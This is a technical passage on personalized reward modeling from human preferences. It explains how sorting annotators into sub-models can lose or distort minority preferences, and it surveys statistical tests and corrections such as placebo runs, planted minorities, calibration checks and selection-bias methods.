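| Minority view | The answer usually stays the same | The same taste keeps appearing |

In the 90/10 example, somebody who chooses the gentle reply once has a 31% chance of belonging to the gentle camp. Choosing it a second time raises the chance to 64%, and a third time raises it to 88%. A developer could therefore ask again about the comparisons that fit worst instead of deleting them. The calculation assumes that people do not just remember and repeat their previous answers.

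*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could be chance.

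Members of both camps in the 90/10 example would also repeat their choices 68% of the time, so the consistency assumed there is realistic. But the figure would be the same if people had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This also filters out difficult pairs, but it relies on people's own reports of their certainty, so a strongly held minority view can pass the filter.

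Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no real opinion. They attributed another 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

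When data is sorted by fit, an annotator without an opinion belongs in no group, because a sub-model for that person would only reproduce noise. An annotator whose judgment depends on what comes to mind has real preferences, but a fixed score cannot express them. The researchers classified the cases by judging the content, however, and the percentages do not describe annotators in general because all 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent.

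Repeating a question also doesn't show whether annotators interpret it the same way. If some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting, all of them could answer consistently, and the developer would find two stable groups. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy in this case is a clearer question rather than a separate model for each group.

### What a blend of sub-models can express

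A new user arrives after training. With a fixed set of sub-models, the developer can assign this person to one of them or combine their scores:

r_new = w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K.

If the weights must be positive and add up to one, the blend can only represent preferences that lie between the existing ones. Suppose one sub-model rewards gentleness, with weight w, and another rewards detail. The last column describes a newcomer who likes gentle replies and dislikes detailed ones.

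| Reply | Gentleness sub-model | Detail sub-model | Blend | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, brief | 1 | 0 | w | 1 |
| Gentle, detailed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blunt, brief | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt, detailed | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | −1 |

A blend can serve people who value both qualities, in any proportion. But for the newcomer, every blend scores the gentle, detailed reply at least as high as the gentle, brief one. The best available choice is w = 1, which ignores detail. Subtracting the detail score from the gentleness score would reproduce the newcomer's column exactly, but this requires a negative weight on the detail sub-model. No weights, positive or negative, can represent someone who mainly wants humor if neither sub-model's score depends on humor. A fixed blend also cannot represent a person who wants gentle feedback on a child's story and blunt feedback on their own.

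Luo and colleagues use positive weights that add up to one. They extract many possible preference directions from one large dataset, using a standard method for finding the main ways in which data vary. They then weight direction k for a new user by

exp(−ℓₖ) / [exp(−ℓ₁) + … + exp(−ℓ_K)],

where ℓₖ is its average loss on the user's comparisons. They note that the opposite of each direction also has to be considered, which makes it possible to represent a dislike of detail. Some directions captured tastes that a single reward model missed. With a small base model, the best of 100 directions matched 96% of judgments about humor, against 69% for the single model. The researchers picked the best direction using the test results, which inflates the figure. But if all 100 had been guessing, the best would have reached only about 64% on a test of 80 comparisons.

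Other methods have the same basic limit, including Wang and colleagues' router adaptation, which changes the weights on frozen experts. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns features from many people's comparisons, then freezes them and fits only a new user's coefficients. A few answers can be enough to fit these coefficients, but the method can't capture a preference that requires a new feature.

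### New users are not always new preferences

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), an early method for inferring a user's taste from a few answers. An encoder network takes several comparisons from the same person and outputs a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarizes the person's taste. The reward model then uses z to score each response. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes distributions of z that stray far from a standard distribution. Because z can vary continuously, the method does not force people into a fixed number of groups.

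In language tests with GPT-2, where some simulated users valued helpfulness and others honesty, VPL raised accuracy on comparisons from 50% for a single reward model to 75%. With four types of user, accuracy rose from 53% to 61%. But the test users were of the same two or four types as those in training, and the researchers had removed the comparisons on which all types agreed. The results show that VPL could recognize a known type from a few answers, but give little evidence of how it would handle a type that was absent from training.

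Later tests used real people, and the gains were much smaller. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, trained on half of the users in two datasets and adapted to the other half using a few comparisons from each. PRISM supplied 1,287 users. The other dataset, in which people compare summaries of Reddit posts, supplied 40. Accuracy on the unseen users was as follows:

| Method | How it represents a new user | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
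|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Same scores for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | Inferred summary z | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | Weights on typical users | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | Weights on shared reward functions | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe | Written description of the user | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Weights adjusted from a learned starting point | 64.9% | 69.0% |

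Cai and colleagues' own method, Meta Reward Modeling, looks for starting weights that a single training step can adapt to a new person. It did best, but beat the single model by only about 1 point. With features from a newer reward model, it reached 65.2% and 69.6%, but most of the other methods did not have those features. Using more than two shared reward functions brought no clear benefit. That may mean people's tastes differ in few ways, or that a handful of comparisons is too few to reveal more differences.

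Every method was about as accurate on unseen users as on those it had trained on. This is only limited evidence that the methods can handle new preferences, because the researchers divided the users at random, so almost any common taste among the unseen users also appeared in training. A test of new preferences would exclude everybody with a particular taste from training and then measure how well the system serves them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets up a related problem, where one model infers a new person's reward function from examples in its input, but it too assumes that each person's score is a weighted sum of shared features.

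### Giving hard-to-learn users more weight

Cai and colleagues also try to protect people whom the average neglects. During training, they multiply each user's loss ℓ by

σ((ℓ − τ)/γ),

where τ is a threshold set so that half the users in a batch count as hard to learn, and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss is one point above the threshold gets a weight of 0.88, and one whose loss is a point below gets 0.12. The main experiments used batches of two users, so "hard to learn" meant harder than one other randomly chosen person.

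This reweighting raised accuracy for the worst-served 10% of unseen PRISM users only slightly, from 37.2% to 37.9%. Concentrating on the hardest tenth of users instead of the hardest half lowered overall accuracy and did not help the worst-served users.

An accuracy below 50% for the worst 10% of users doesn't show that PRISM contains a group whose tastes the model reverses, because chance could also produce it. The researchers picked these users by their test scores. If the model were right 65% of the time for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

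The reweighting, like a difficulty filter, relies only on loss. Cai and colleagues describe hard-to-learn users as people with "unique or inconsistent feedback", and the method gives both kinds extra weight, so a careless annotator can gain influence along with a member of a minority. It would help to also check whether annotators give the same answers when asked again, since high loss with stable answers suggests a preference the model has not captured.

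### Leaving room for groups that do not exist yet

A developer can add an outlier component rather than force every newcomer into the existing sub-models. This extra group gives both options in every choice a 50% probability. People whose choices every real sub-model predicts worse than chance are assigned to it, which keeps their data from distorting the real sub-models.

Suppose 10,000 annotators each judge ten pairs on which the blunt and gentle sub-models both predict the formal reply with 80% probability. This prediction is right for about 9,900 people. The other 100 have a new preference and choose the informal reply 80% of the time. If the developer gives the outlier component a prior share of 5%, anyone who chose the informal reply at least six times is assigned to it. That includes 97 of the 100 people with the new preference and 63 ordinary annotators who made unusual choices by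 chance. Someone who clicked at random would have a 38% chance of being assigned to it. The component does not learn the new preference, so that preference is still ignored unless the developer looks for groups among the outliers.

A refusal threshold works similarly but needs no extra group. The system leaves a person unassigned if even the best sub-model fits them too poorly, and perhaps serves them with a general model. The threshold uses absolute fit, which ordinary assignment weights leave out. The developer should compare each person's loss with the loss expected under that sub-model, because even a typical member has a high loss on choices between nearly equal options.

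With short records, any threshold produces many mistakes. If each annotator judges only three pairs, refusing those who chose the informal reply at least twice catches 90 of the 100 newcomers but also about 1,030 ordinary people. Refusing only those who chose it all three times catches just 79 ordinary people, but only 51 newcomers.

Models that add groups as data arrive also try to learn the new preference. In a common version, each existing group has a prior weight proportional to its size, while a possible new group has a small fixed weight. An annotator starts a new group if the better fit outweighs this disadvantage, so the improvement needed grows with the number of people already sorted. Suppose the new group has a weight of 1 and all choice rates are considered equally likely for it. After 100 annotators, a person with ten comparisons needs at least seven informal choices to start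 a group, which 88% of the new camp would make. After 10,000, the person needs at least nine, and only 38% of the camp would qualify. Later members can join a group that somebody else has started, which is a little easier than starting one.

The rising bar limits false groups. If it stayed at seven, about nine of the 9,900 ordinary annotators would clear it by chance, and each could start a group that represents nobody's lasting taste. With the bar at nine, probably none would clear it by chance. A developer can lower the bar by giving new groups more prior weight, but this produces more false groups.

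*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) also does not fix the number of groups in advance, but it uses a threshold to decide which users to connect. A strict threshold can separate people with the same taste because their few comparisons happened to differ, while a loose one can connect a small group to a large one, which then absorbs the small group's preferences.

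Longer records reduce these chance errors, but a model that describes people wrongly can still produce false groups, a problem critics raised about Dickens and Lang's two wage equations. In that case, more data make the evidence for a nonexistent second group look stronger.

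## How can a developer detect that a value has been lost?

After sorting by fit, each sub-model predicts its own training data well, because the sorting gave it the data that it already predicted well. To find out what went missing, the developer needs evidence that the sorting did not use. Five tests can supply it, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Test | What it needs | What it can reveal |
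|---|---|---|
| Score sub-models on unused comparisons | At least two comparisons per annotator, with identifiers | Distorted sub-models |
| Examine the worst-served people and doubtful assignments | Longer records, with identifiers | Absorbed people |
| Run a placebo | Repeated runs on simulated choices | Groups that do not exist |
| Plant a minority | Hundreds of runs on simulated choices | The smallest minority the method can find |
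| Check pairwise calibration | Several annotators for every pair | Preferences that no sub-model holds |

### Comparisons that played no part in the sorting

The cheapest test splits each annotator's record. The developer sorts and trains on one part, then scores each person's assigned sub-model on the other.

Take the 90/10 example, in which the majority chooses the blunt reply (A) 80% of the time and the minority chooses the gentle reply (B) 80% of the time. If the developer sorts single comparisons, one sub-model gets all the A-choices and the other gets all the B-choices, so both fit their data perfectly. Now let everyone make a second comparison. Among people who first chose A, the share who choose it again is

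(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.74 = 0.58 / 0.74 = 78%.

Among people who first chose B, the share who choose it again is

(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.26 = 0.10 / 0.26 = 38%.

The "minority" sub-model is therefore wrong about most of its own group's choices. Together, the two sub-models are right 68% of the time, while a single model that always predicted A would be right 74% of the time.

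The 38% who chose B again are some evidence of a minority, because if everybody chose A 74% of the time, only 26% of the people who first chose B would choose it again. But two answers per person can show only that people differ in some lasting way, not whether anybody prefers B.

With longer records, the developer can compare each sub-model's predictions with fresh choices by its cluster. When annotators make five comparisons each and the sorting accounts for group size, the minority's sub-model predicts B 88% of the time, while its cluster chooses B in only 75% of fresh comparisons. Fresh choices remove the exaggeration that comes from selecting one-sided records, but their rate is still below the minority's true rate of 80% because the cluster includes some majority members. Absorption is much harder to detect, because the quarter of the minority that ends up in the majority's cluster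 lowers that cluster's rate of choosing A only from 80% to 78%.

### Why an ordinary significance test fails

A developer might instead test whether two clusters make significantly different choices. This test is invalid on the data used to form the clusters, because the algorithm formed them by separating observations that differ. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) illustrates this with 100 observations of pure noise. Clustering divides them into three groups with clearly separate averages, and a standard test reports significant differences far too often.

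The same error makes estimates look more precise than they are. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reports how often standard 90% confidence intervals included the true difference between two estimated clusters. They included it only 37% of the time when the data contained no real clusters, and 91% of the time when the signal was strong. The error is therefore worst when the developer has most reason to doubt that the groups exist.

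Splitting the annotators into two samples does not fix this. If the developer trains the sub-models on half the people and then assigns the other half by fit, the second half's choices determine their clusters, so those choices differ between clusters by construction. Gao, Bien and Witten found the same problem in simulations. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, that a rare group may disappear from one of the samples. If three annotators share a taste, a random split puts all three in the same half about a quarter of the time.

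A developer can split each person's record, forming clusters with one set of comparisons and testing for a difference with the other. This works if an annotator chooses B with the same probability θ in each of their n comparisons, because the number of B-choices in m of them is then independent of the number in the remaining n − m, while both depend on θ. The split is a simple case of data thinning, which *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) presents as a way to check clusters when an ordinary split is unsuitable. In the 90/10 example with two comparisons each, 78% of the people who first chose A choose A the second time, compared with 62% of those who first chose B. About 160 people would be enough to put this difference at two standard errors. In a uniform population, the expected difference would be zero.

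This works only if nothing except the person's lasting taste links the two parts. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) reports that leftover dependence between the parts produced too many false positives in simulated genetic data. An annotator's mood during one session could have the same effect, so the developer should not divide a session, or a group of comparisons that share a prompt, between the two parts.

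Selective inference avoids splitting. Gao, Bien and Witten calculate how often the averages would differ by at least the observed amount if the true averages were equal, counting only datasets that would have produced the same two clusters. To find those datasets, they move the two clusters closer together or further apart and check when the algorithm still returns them. In one example, the averages are 4 units apart, and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance above 2.8. The p-value is therefore

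P(distance ≥ 4, given that distance ≥ 2.8),

with both probabilities calculated as if the true averages were equal. An ordinary test would leave out the condition and make the result look more surprising than it is.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the method to k-means. *Robust Inference Methods for Latent Group Panel Models under Possible Group Non-Separation* (2025) presents a version for panel data, which is closer to repeated choices by the same annotator. In its simulations without real groups, ordinary tests rejected true hypotheses far too often, while the corrected tests did so in 4% to 7% of runs on the main hypotheses, close to the intended 5%. But these corrections depend on the clustering algorithm and on assumptions about the data, such as normally distributed noise. None covers a loop that retrains neural reward models on choices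 between two responses, so splitting each person's record is more practical.

### The worst-served people and doubtful assignments

Absorbed people barely change the averages, so the developer should also look at individual annotators. The developer can report accuracy for the worst-served tenth, picking those people on one half of their comparisons and scoring them on the other. If the same comparisons were used for both, chance alone could make the figure low, as with the PRISM users. Neufeld, Perry and Witten describe the same effect, the winner's curse, for the candidate with the highest score.

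Suppose annotators make 20 comparisons each and a single reward model always predicts A. The worst-served tenth would look like this in two populations:

| Population | Accuracy on the ten comparisons used to pick them | Accuracy on the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 example | 20% | 23% |
| Everyone chooses A 74% of the time | 48% | 74% |

The apparent problem vanishes on fresh comparisons in the uniform population but persists in the 90/10 example, because nearly all the people picked there belong to the minority. A fresh score well below 50% is particularly informative, since annotators who answered at random would score about 50%. The test can miss a minority that disagrees with the majority on only a few prompts, because its members may be well served on the rest.

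The developer can also construct a confidence set for each annotator, listing the camps they could plausibly belong to, as Dzemski and Okui did for countries and groups. With two known camps, a simple version removes a camp from an annotator's list if its members would produce a record at least as unusual as the annotator's less than 10% of the time. With three comparisons per annotator, 48% of annotators in the 90/10 example keep both camps on their lists. With five, every list contains only one camp, which is correct for 94% of each camp's members.

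That figure can mislead because these lists match a sorting that ignores group size, so 36% of the people listed as gentle again come from the majority. Joint confidence sets prevent this by limiting the chance of even one error among all annotators. For 1,000 annotators and a 10% limit, the chance of error for each person has to be 0.01%. Ten comparisons per person would then be enough to place about 68% of each group, and 20 would be enough to place 97%.

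Testing all group assignments jointly can leave far more of them uncertain than testing each one separately. Dzemski and Okui sorted the 50 US states by whether unemployment rose or fell with the minimum wage. When each state was tested separately, 47 had a clear group at the 10% level, but only four did when the test covered all states jointly. In their simulations of 50 units in three groups, the best-fitting assignment was right for every unit in at most 41% of runs, and in some settings almost never.

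When a person's group is uncertain, conclusions about that person should reflect that uncertainty. Nishi and Okui (2026), in *Inference methods for unit-specific coefficients in panel data models*, calculate a range of values for each plausible group and report all the ranges together. In four states, the minimum wage had appeared to reduce restaurant employment, but the effect was no longer significant under this method. For an annotator who might belong to either camp, the method would give a chance of choosing A near 20% or near 80%, rather than an estimate of 50%, which would describe neither camp.

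Soft-assignment weights measure uncertainty with less computation, but Hur, Nath and Allen (2026) point out in *Inference for Clustering* that the weights may be poorly calibrated. Their alternative gives each person a list of possible groups. It draws random labels from the weights and uses separate data to decide how many groups each list must include, aiming for lists that contain the right group for, say, 90% of people overall. This guarantee is weak for minorities because, in the 90/10 example, lists that named only the blunt camp would meet the 90% target but be wrong for the entire minority.

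### A population with no groups

The placebo test measures how much group structure the method finds when there is none. The developer fits a single reward model to all the data, then replaces every recorded choice with a random draw from that model's predicted probabilities. The annotators, prompts and number of comparisons per person stay the same. The developer runs the entire method on these data, including the choice of how many sub-models to train, and repeats this with perhaps 100 sets of random draws. If the improvement on the real data is not larger than on nearly all the placebo datasets, it is not evidence of groups.

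In the 90/10 example, with five comparisons per annotator and a rule that ignores group size, the best-fitting pair of sub-models lowers the average log-loss on its own training data from 0.573 to 0.463. Splitting the annotators at the same point in a uniform population that chooses A 74% of the time lowers it from 0.573 to 0.502, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain would occur without any groups.

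Geneticists use a similar method called ClusterDE, which generates synthetic cells of a single type and runs the full analysis on them. Bi and colleagues caution that such a test is valid only if the synthetic data reproduce whatever creates false groups in the real data. Correlation between a person's answers can create false groups. *Finite Mixtures of Generalized Estimating Equations for Clustering Multivariate Correlated Outcomes* (2026) simulated yes-or-no responses from three groups. Every method tested almost always found three groups when the responses within a group were independent, but a method that did not model correlation tended to find too many when they were correlated.

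A placebo that draws every choice independently would not reveal this problem. The developer could run a second placebo in which everyone has the same taste but some people choose more consistently than others. To simulate this, the developer could multiply each person's score gaps by a random positive number. If the method finds as many groups in this placebo as in the real data, the real groups may reflect differences in attention rather than taste.

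A method can pass a placebo test and still lose real groups. One that always merges small groups into large ones would find no false groups but lose every minority.

### A minority of known size

To measure that loss, the developer can add a minority to simulated data and check whether the method finds it. One experiment that would do this runs as follows:

1. Simulate 3,000 annotators who share one taste, using the placebo procedure.
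2. Choose a property that the developer can measure, such as gentleness, and collect pairs of responses that clearly differ in it.
3. Select a share s of the annotators at random. On these pairs, let them choose the gentler response with probability 0.8, and let everyone else choose the blunter one with probability 0.8.
4. Give each person n of these pairs for training, ten more for testing only, and a realistic number of ordinary comparisons.
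5. Run the full method without the true labels, including any data filters.
6. Score each planted person on the ten test pairs, using the sub-model to which the method assigned that person.
7. Repeat this 20 times for every combination of s = 50%, 10%, 5% and 1% with n = 3, 5, 10 and 20.

This takes 320 runs, so the developer may want to train only the final layer of each reward model. For reference, each run should also train one model on everybody and separate models with the true labels. The developer can then plot, against s and n,

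recovery = (accuracy after sorting − accuracy of one model) / (accuracy with true labels − accuracy of one model),

where all three accuracies are for planted people. Zero means that sorting helped them no more than a single model would, and one means that it did as well as the true labels.

Accuracy cannot show whether a sub-model exaggerates, so the developer should also compare its predicted rate of gentle choices with the true 80%. The developer can identify the kind of loss with two more counts. If most of the people in the planted people's sub-model are others, the planted people have been absorbed. The more of their comparisons the filters delete, the more their preferences are ignored.

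As a benchmark, the next table gives the share of planted people whom a rule would assign correctly if it were given both camps' preferences and sizes.

| Minority's share | 3 comparisons | 5 comparisons | 10 comparisons | 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 94% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 51% | 74% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 51% | 74% | 88% | 99% |
| 1% | 0% | 33% | 88% | 99% |

With a 1% minority and three comparisons per person, the rule assigns every member of the minority to the majority's cluster. A minority member is 64 times as likely as a majority member to make three gentle choices, but the majority is 99 times as large. If the developer's method matches a low benchmark, the main remedy is to collect more comparisons from each person. If it falls well below a high benchmark, the problem is in how it learns the sub-models. A rule that ignores group size can identify more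 of the minority than these benchmarks, but it also puts more of the majority into the minority's cluster.

The developer should plot every run as well as the average, because an average recovery of 50% could hide that the method found nearly all of a minority's members in some runs and none in others. This may happen with a 1% minority, which has only 30 members here.

Planted minorities are probably easier to find than real ones, because their members all have the same taste and it concerns a property the developer already knows how to measure. The developer should therefore also run tests with a weaker preference, for example 65%, and with pairs that differ less clearly. If the method loses a planted minority of 2%, the absence of a small cluster in the real data is not evidence against a minority of that size.

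### Do the sub-models' votes match people's votes?

The last test does not need to know who made which comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, treat a set of reward models as voters. If model k has weight αₖ, the share of the vote for A over B is

v(A, B) = the sum of αₖ over all models that score A above B.

A set of models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of models that prefer A matches the share of people who prefer A. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares. Measuring it requires several people's judgments of each pair, but many datasets lack these or keep only the majority label.

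Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally hard. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always do it, even for a single prompt and with the exact shares known. Approximate calibration needs few models, and a number proportional to 1/ε is enough for an error of ε. This is similar to how a small opinion poll can be fairly accurate. If the developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 for 25 people. But 78% of the time, those 25 people would include nobody from a 1% minority. A set of models can therefore be well calibrated on average and still leave out a small group entirely.

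Another of their theorems supports this point by showing that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views without worsening calibration much. This is reassuring if those models endorse something harmful, but it also applies to harmless preferences. If a 10% minority always chose the gentle reply and everyone else always chose the blunt one, removing the minority's model would add only 0.1² = 0.01 to the calibration error. For a 1% minority, it would add 0.0001.

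The researchers also trained sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets, three with human judgments and one with scores from other models. Instead of sorting the data, they trained each new model on the difference between people's votes and the votes of the models already in the set. On new prompts, two to four models were often better calibrated than any single model that always picks one side could be, and improvement slowed after about six. The models also ranked responses differently from one another. The calibration comparison uses a weak baseline, however, because a model that always picks one side cannot represent a split vote. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 74% share exactly, although an assistant trained on it would still reflect only one set of preferences.

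With few annotators per pair, measured error also includes sampling noise. If 90% of people prefer A and four people judge the pair, even a perfect set of models has an expected error of 0.9 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.0225, more than twice the error added by omitting the 10% minority. The noise adds the same amount on average for every set of models, so with enough pairs the developer can still compare two sets.

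The largest problem is that a bad sorting can pass the test. In the 90/10 example, sorting single comparisons produces one sub-model that always favors A, with 74% of the data, and another that always favors B, with 26%. If the developer uses those shares as weights, the vote is 74% for A, which exactly matches people's choices. The faithful pair of sub-models has weights of 90% and 10%, so its vote is 90% for A and its error is (0.90 − 0.74)² ≈ 0.026. The faithful pair scores worse because the definition assumes that each person always makes the same choice, but people in this example depart from their usual choice 20% of the time.

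Averaging the sub-models' predicted probabilities instead of counting votes would remove the penalty, but the bad sorting would still pass. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that vote shares cannot identify the underlying groups, and they do not try to recover them. Recovering the groups would require records that link each person's answers, as it would with single anonymous comparisons.

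## Which corrections work, and what do they require?

Once a test reveals a lost preference, the developer's options for restoring it depend mainly on two kinds of records. Annotator identifiers let the developer correct for people who ended up in the wrong cluster, and a log of skipped or deleted comparisons lets the developer correct for missing data. Without these records, the developer can still work out which preferences are consistent with the data, or change how the sub-models train.

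### Correcting for people in the wrong cluster

Social scientists often sort survey respondents into hidden types and then ask how the types differ in, say, income. Treating the sorted types as the true ones biases the answer, because some people are in the wrong type. *Estimating Latent Structure Models with Categorical Variables* (Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars, 2004) proposed correcting this bias using the rate of sorting errors.

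The 90/10 example with two comparisons per annotator shows how it works. When the sorting accounts for group size, the minority makes up 64% of its own cluster and 4% of the majority's. Let b be the rate at which the minority truly chooses the gentle reply (B), and a the rate at which the majority does. On fresh comparisons, which the sorting did not use, the two clusters choose B at these rates:

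minority's cluster: 0.64b + 0.36a = 58.4%

majority's cluster: 0.04b + 0.96a = 22.4%

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives 0.60(b − a) = 36%, so b exceeds a by 60 percentage points. Substituting this into either line gives a = 20% and b = 80%, which are the true rates.

To train a whole reward model, the developer can turn the same calculation into weights. For the minority's sub-model, each person in the minority's cluster gets a weight of 1.6, and each person in the majority's cluster gets −0.067. The negative weights subtract the expected contribution of majority members misplaced in the minority's cluster. Negative weights are risky with neural networks because the model can lower its loss by predicting those comparisons badly. If the only person who judged a pair has a negative weight, the model can lower its loss without limit by getting that pair more and more wrong.

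Bakk and Kuha (2020), in *Relating latent class membership to external variables*, an overview of these methods, recommend a different version for categorical outcomes, which would include choices between responses. Vermunt developed it in 2010. It keeps the error rates fixed and maximizes an ordinary likelihood. For an annotator in the minority's cluster, that likelihood is

0.64 × L(minority) + 0.36 × L(majority),

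where each L is the likelihood of the person's fresh choices under that camp's sub-model. For someone in the majority's cluster, the weights are 0.04 and 0.96. This amounts to soft assignment in which a person's cluster supplies the starting probabilities, and no weight is negative.

The correction reduces precision. With 1,000 annotators who each make one fresh comparison, the corrected estimate of b has a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 4 points if the developer knew everyone's true camp. Matching the 4-point error would take about four times as many annotators. The correction also leaves everyone in the same cluster, so the 36% of the minority in the majority's cluster still get the wrong assistant.

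It is most useful when the developer sorts people with one set of questions and trains on another. For example, every annotator could answer the same ten comparisons about tone, and the developer could form the clusters from those answers alone. Bakk and Kuha generally advise keeping the two stages apart, because fitting everything together lets the outcome change the groups. When Bakk and Kuha added income to a model that sorted Americans by their parents' education and their father's job, the classes changed so much that the two did not report the estimates.

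### When the error rates are wrong

The developer has to estimate the error rates, usually from the fitted sub-models, which the sorting has already distorted. In the example, the minority's sub-model predicts that its members always choose B, and the majority's predicts that its members do so 18% of the time. If both were right, the minority would make up 78% of its own cluster and none of the other. A correction based on these figures raises the estimate of b from 58% to 69%. The true value is 80%, so the correction removes only about half the error.

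The next table keeps the 4% figure for the majority's cluster and varies only what the developer believes about the minority's cluster.

| Assumed share of the minority's cluster that is minority | Corrected rate of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 45% | 107% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 64% (true) | 80% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 100% | 58% |

A developer who overestimates the sorting errors will exaggerate the minority's preference. The developer can tell that something is wrong if the estimated rate is 107%, but an estimate of 98% could be mistaken for a strong preference.

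Soft assignment gives better error rates when each person makes at least three comparisons, which is enough in principle to identify two groups. Bakk and Kuha report that the corrections are reliable when entropy R² is above about 0.5. Entropy R² can be calculated as the share of the initial uncertainty about people's groups that their answers remove. In the 90/10 example, it is 0.41 with two comparisons per person, 0.54 with three and 0.73 with five.

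The rates also have to match the population the developer applies them to. Suppose the developer estimates them on paid annotators, 10% of whom prefer gentleness, and then corrects data from users, 30% of whom do. The same sorting rule would then produce a minority's cluster that is 87% minority. Correcting with the annotators' rates would give b = 99%, even though the users in each camp have the same tastes as the annotators in that camp.

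Estimates for small groups tend to depend most on such assumptions. Bakk and Kuha compared several ways of estimating average income in their three social classes. For the largest class, with 69% of respondents, the estimates ranged from about $21,000 to $27,000. For the smallest, with 7%, they ranged from about $44,000 to $113,000. Bakk and Kuha think this is probably because some of the methods assume a normal distribution, while incomes are skewed and vary more in the higher classes. Choices between two responses avoid that problem, but a correction that assumes a Bradley–Terry model could go wrong in a similar way if people's choices don't fit the model.

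### When comparisons are missing

If annotators skip comparisons or a filter deletes them, the developer must first determine what affects which comparisons are missing. If only recorded facts matter, such as the topic, the reweighting described earlier (importance weighting) is enough. Cortes and colleagues prove that, for some older learning methods, the harm from inaccurate weights grows at most in proportion to the inaccuracy, but their proof doesn't cover neural networks.

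Weighting fails if people skip because of the preference they would have expressed. Howe measured how badly it can fail by simulating 2,000 data points, whose outcome depended on a single input plus noise, and hiding about half of the outcomes. Points were more likely to be hidden if they had high inputs or unusually low outcomes for their input. In the hardest setting, the correlation between the noise in the outcome and the unrecorded influence on selection was 0.9. Howe then trained neural networks to give ranges that should contain the outcome 90% of the time, and checked the ranges where at most 30% of the data remained.

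| Method | Coverage when selection has an instrument | Coverage when it has none |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Exact importance weights | 43.1% | – |
| Heckman's two steps | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Both Heckman equations fitted together | 89.1% | 84.7% |

Exact weights did worse than no correction. Where few points survive selection, the survivors are the most unusual ones, and weighting makes the network rely on them more. Heckman's two-step correction almost eliminated the bias when it had an instrument, but coverage fell to 40.3% without one. Because an instrument also makes selection more random and therefore less harmful, the 40.3% should be compared with the uncorrected coverage without an instrument (28.8%) rather than with one (64.4%). The correction still helped slightly without an instrument, but not enough to be useful.

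The 84.7% in the last row is misleading. Without an instrument, the networks that Howe fitted jointly gave such different predictions that their ranges were wide enough to contain most outcomes. Their average prediction was still off by 0.58, more than the noise's standard deviation of 0.5.

Howe also found that a flexible network can undermine the correction by learning the biased outcomes directly, a problem relevant to large reward models. In one case, the estimated correlation fell to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Fitting the network for a while before estimating the correlation prevented this. The two-step method did not need this precaution.

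Howe used a known rule, which included an instrument, to hide outcomes in two real datasets, one on house prices and one on wine quality. When most data were missing, the two-step method had the smallest calibration error of any method without access to the hidden outcomes. On house prices, its error was 0.051, compared with 0.201 with no correction and 0.235 with exact weights. All these experiments involved predicting numbers from simulated or tabular data, and none used human preferences.

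The closest application to preference data involves search clicks. People can only click on results they are shown. In *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020), Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues corrected for this by first modeling which documents the system showed and then using Heckman's method to predict which ones people would have clicked. Their methods ranked documents more accurately than existing methods when a result's position on the page had little or moderate influence on clicks. The researchers could record the features the system used to decide what to show, but an annotator's reasons for skipping a comparison are much harder to observe.

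### A survey with a known answer

A valid instrument does not guarantee a good correction. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tested Heckman's method on a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Government records showed the employment and earnings of everyone invited, including those who never answered. The researchers also had a good instrument because they randomly offered people different chances, from 0% to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation rose from 45.7% with no incentive to about 52% with the two highest incentives.

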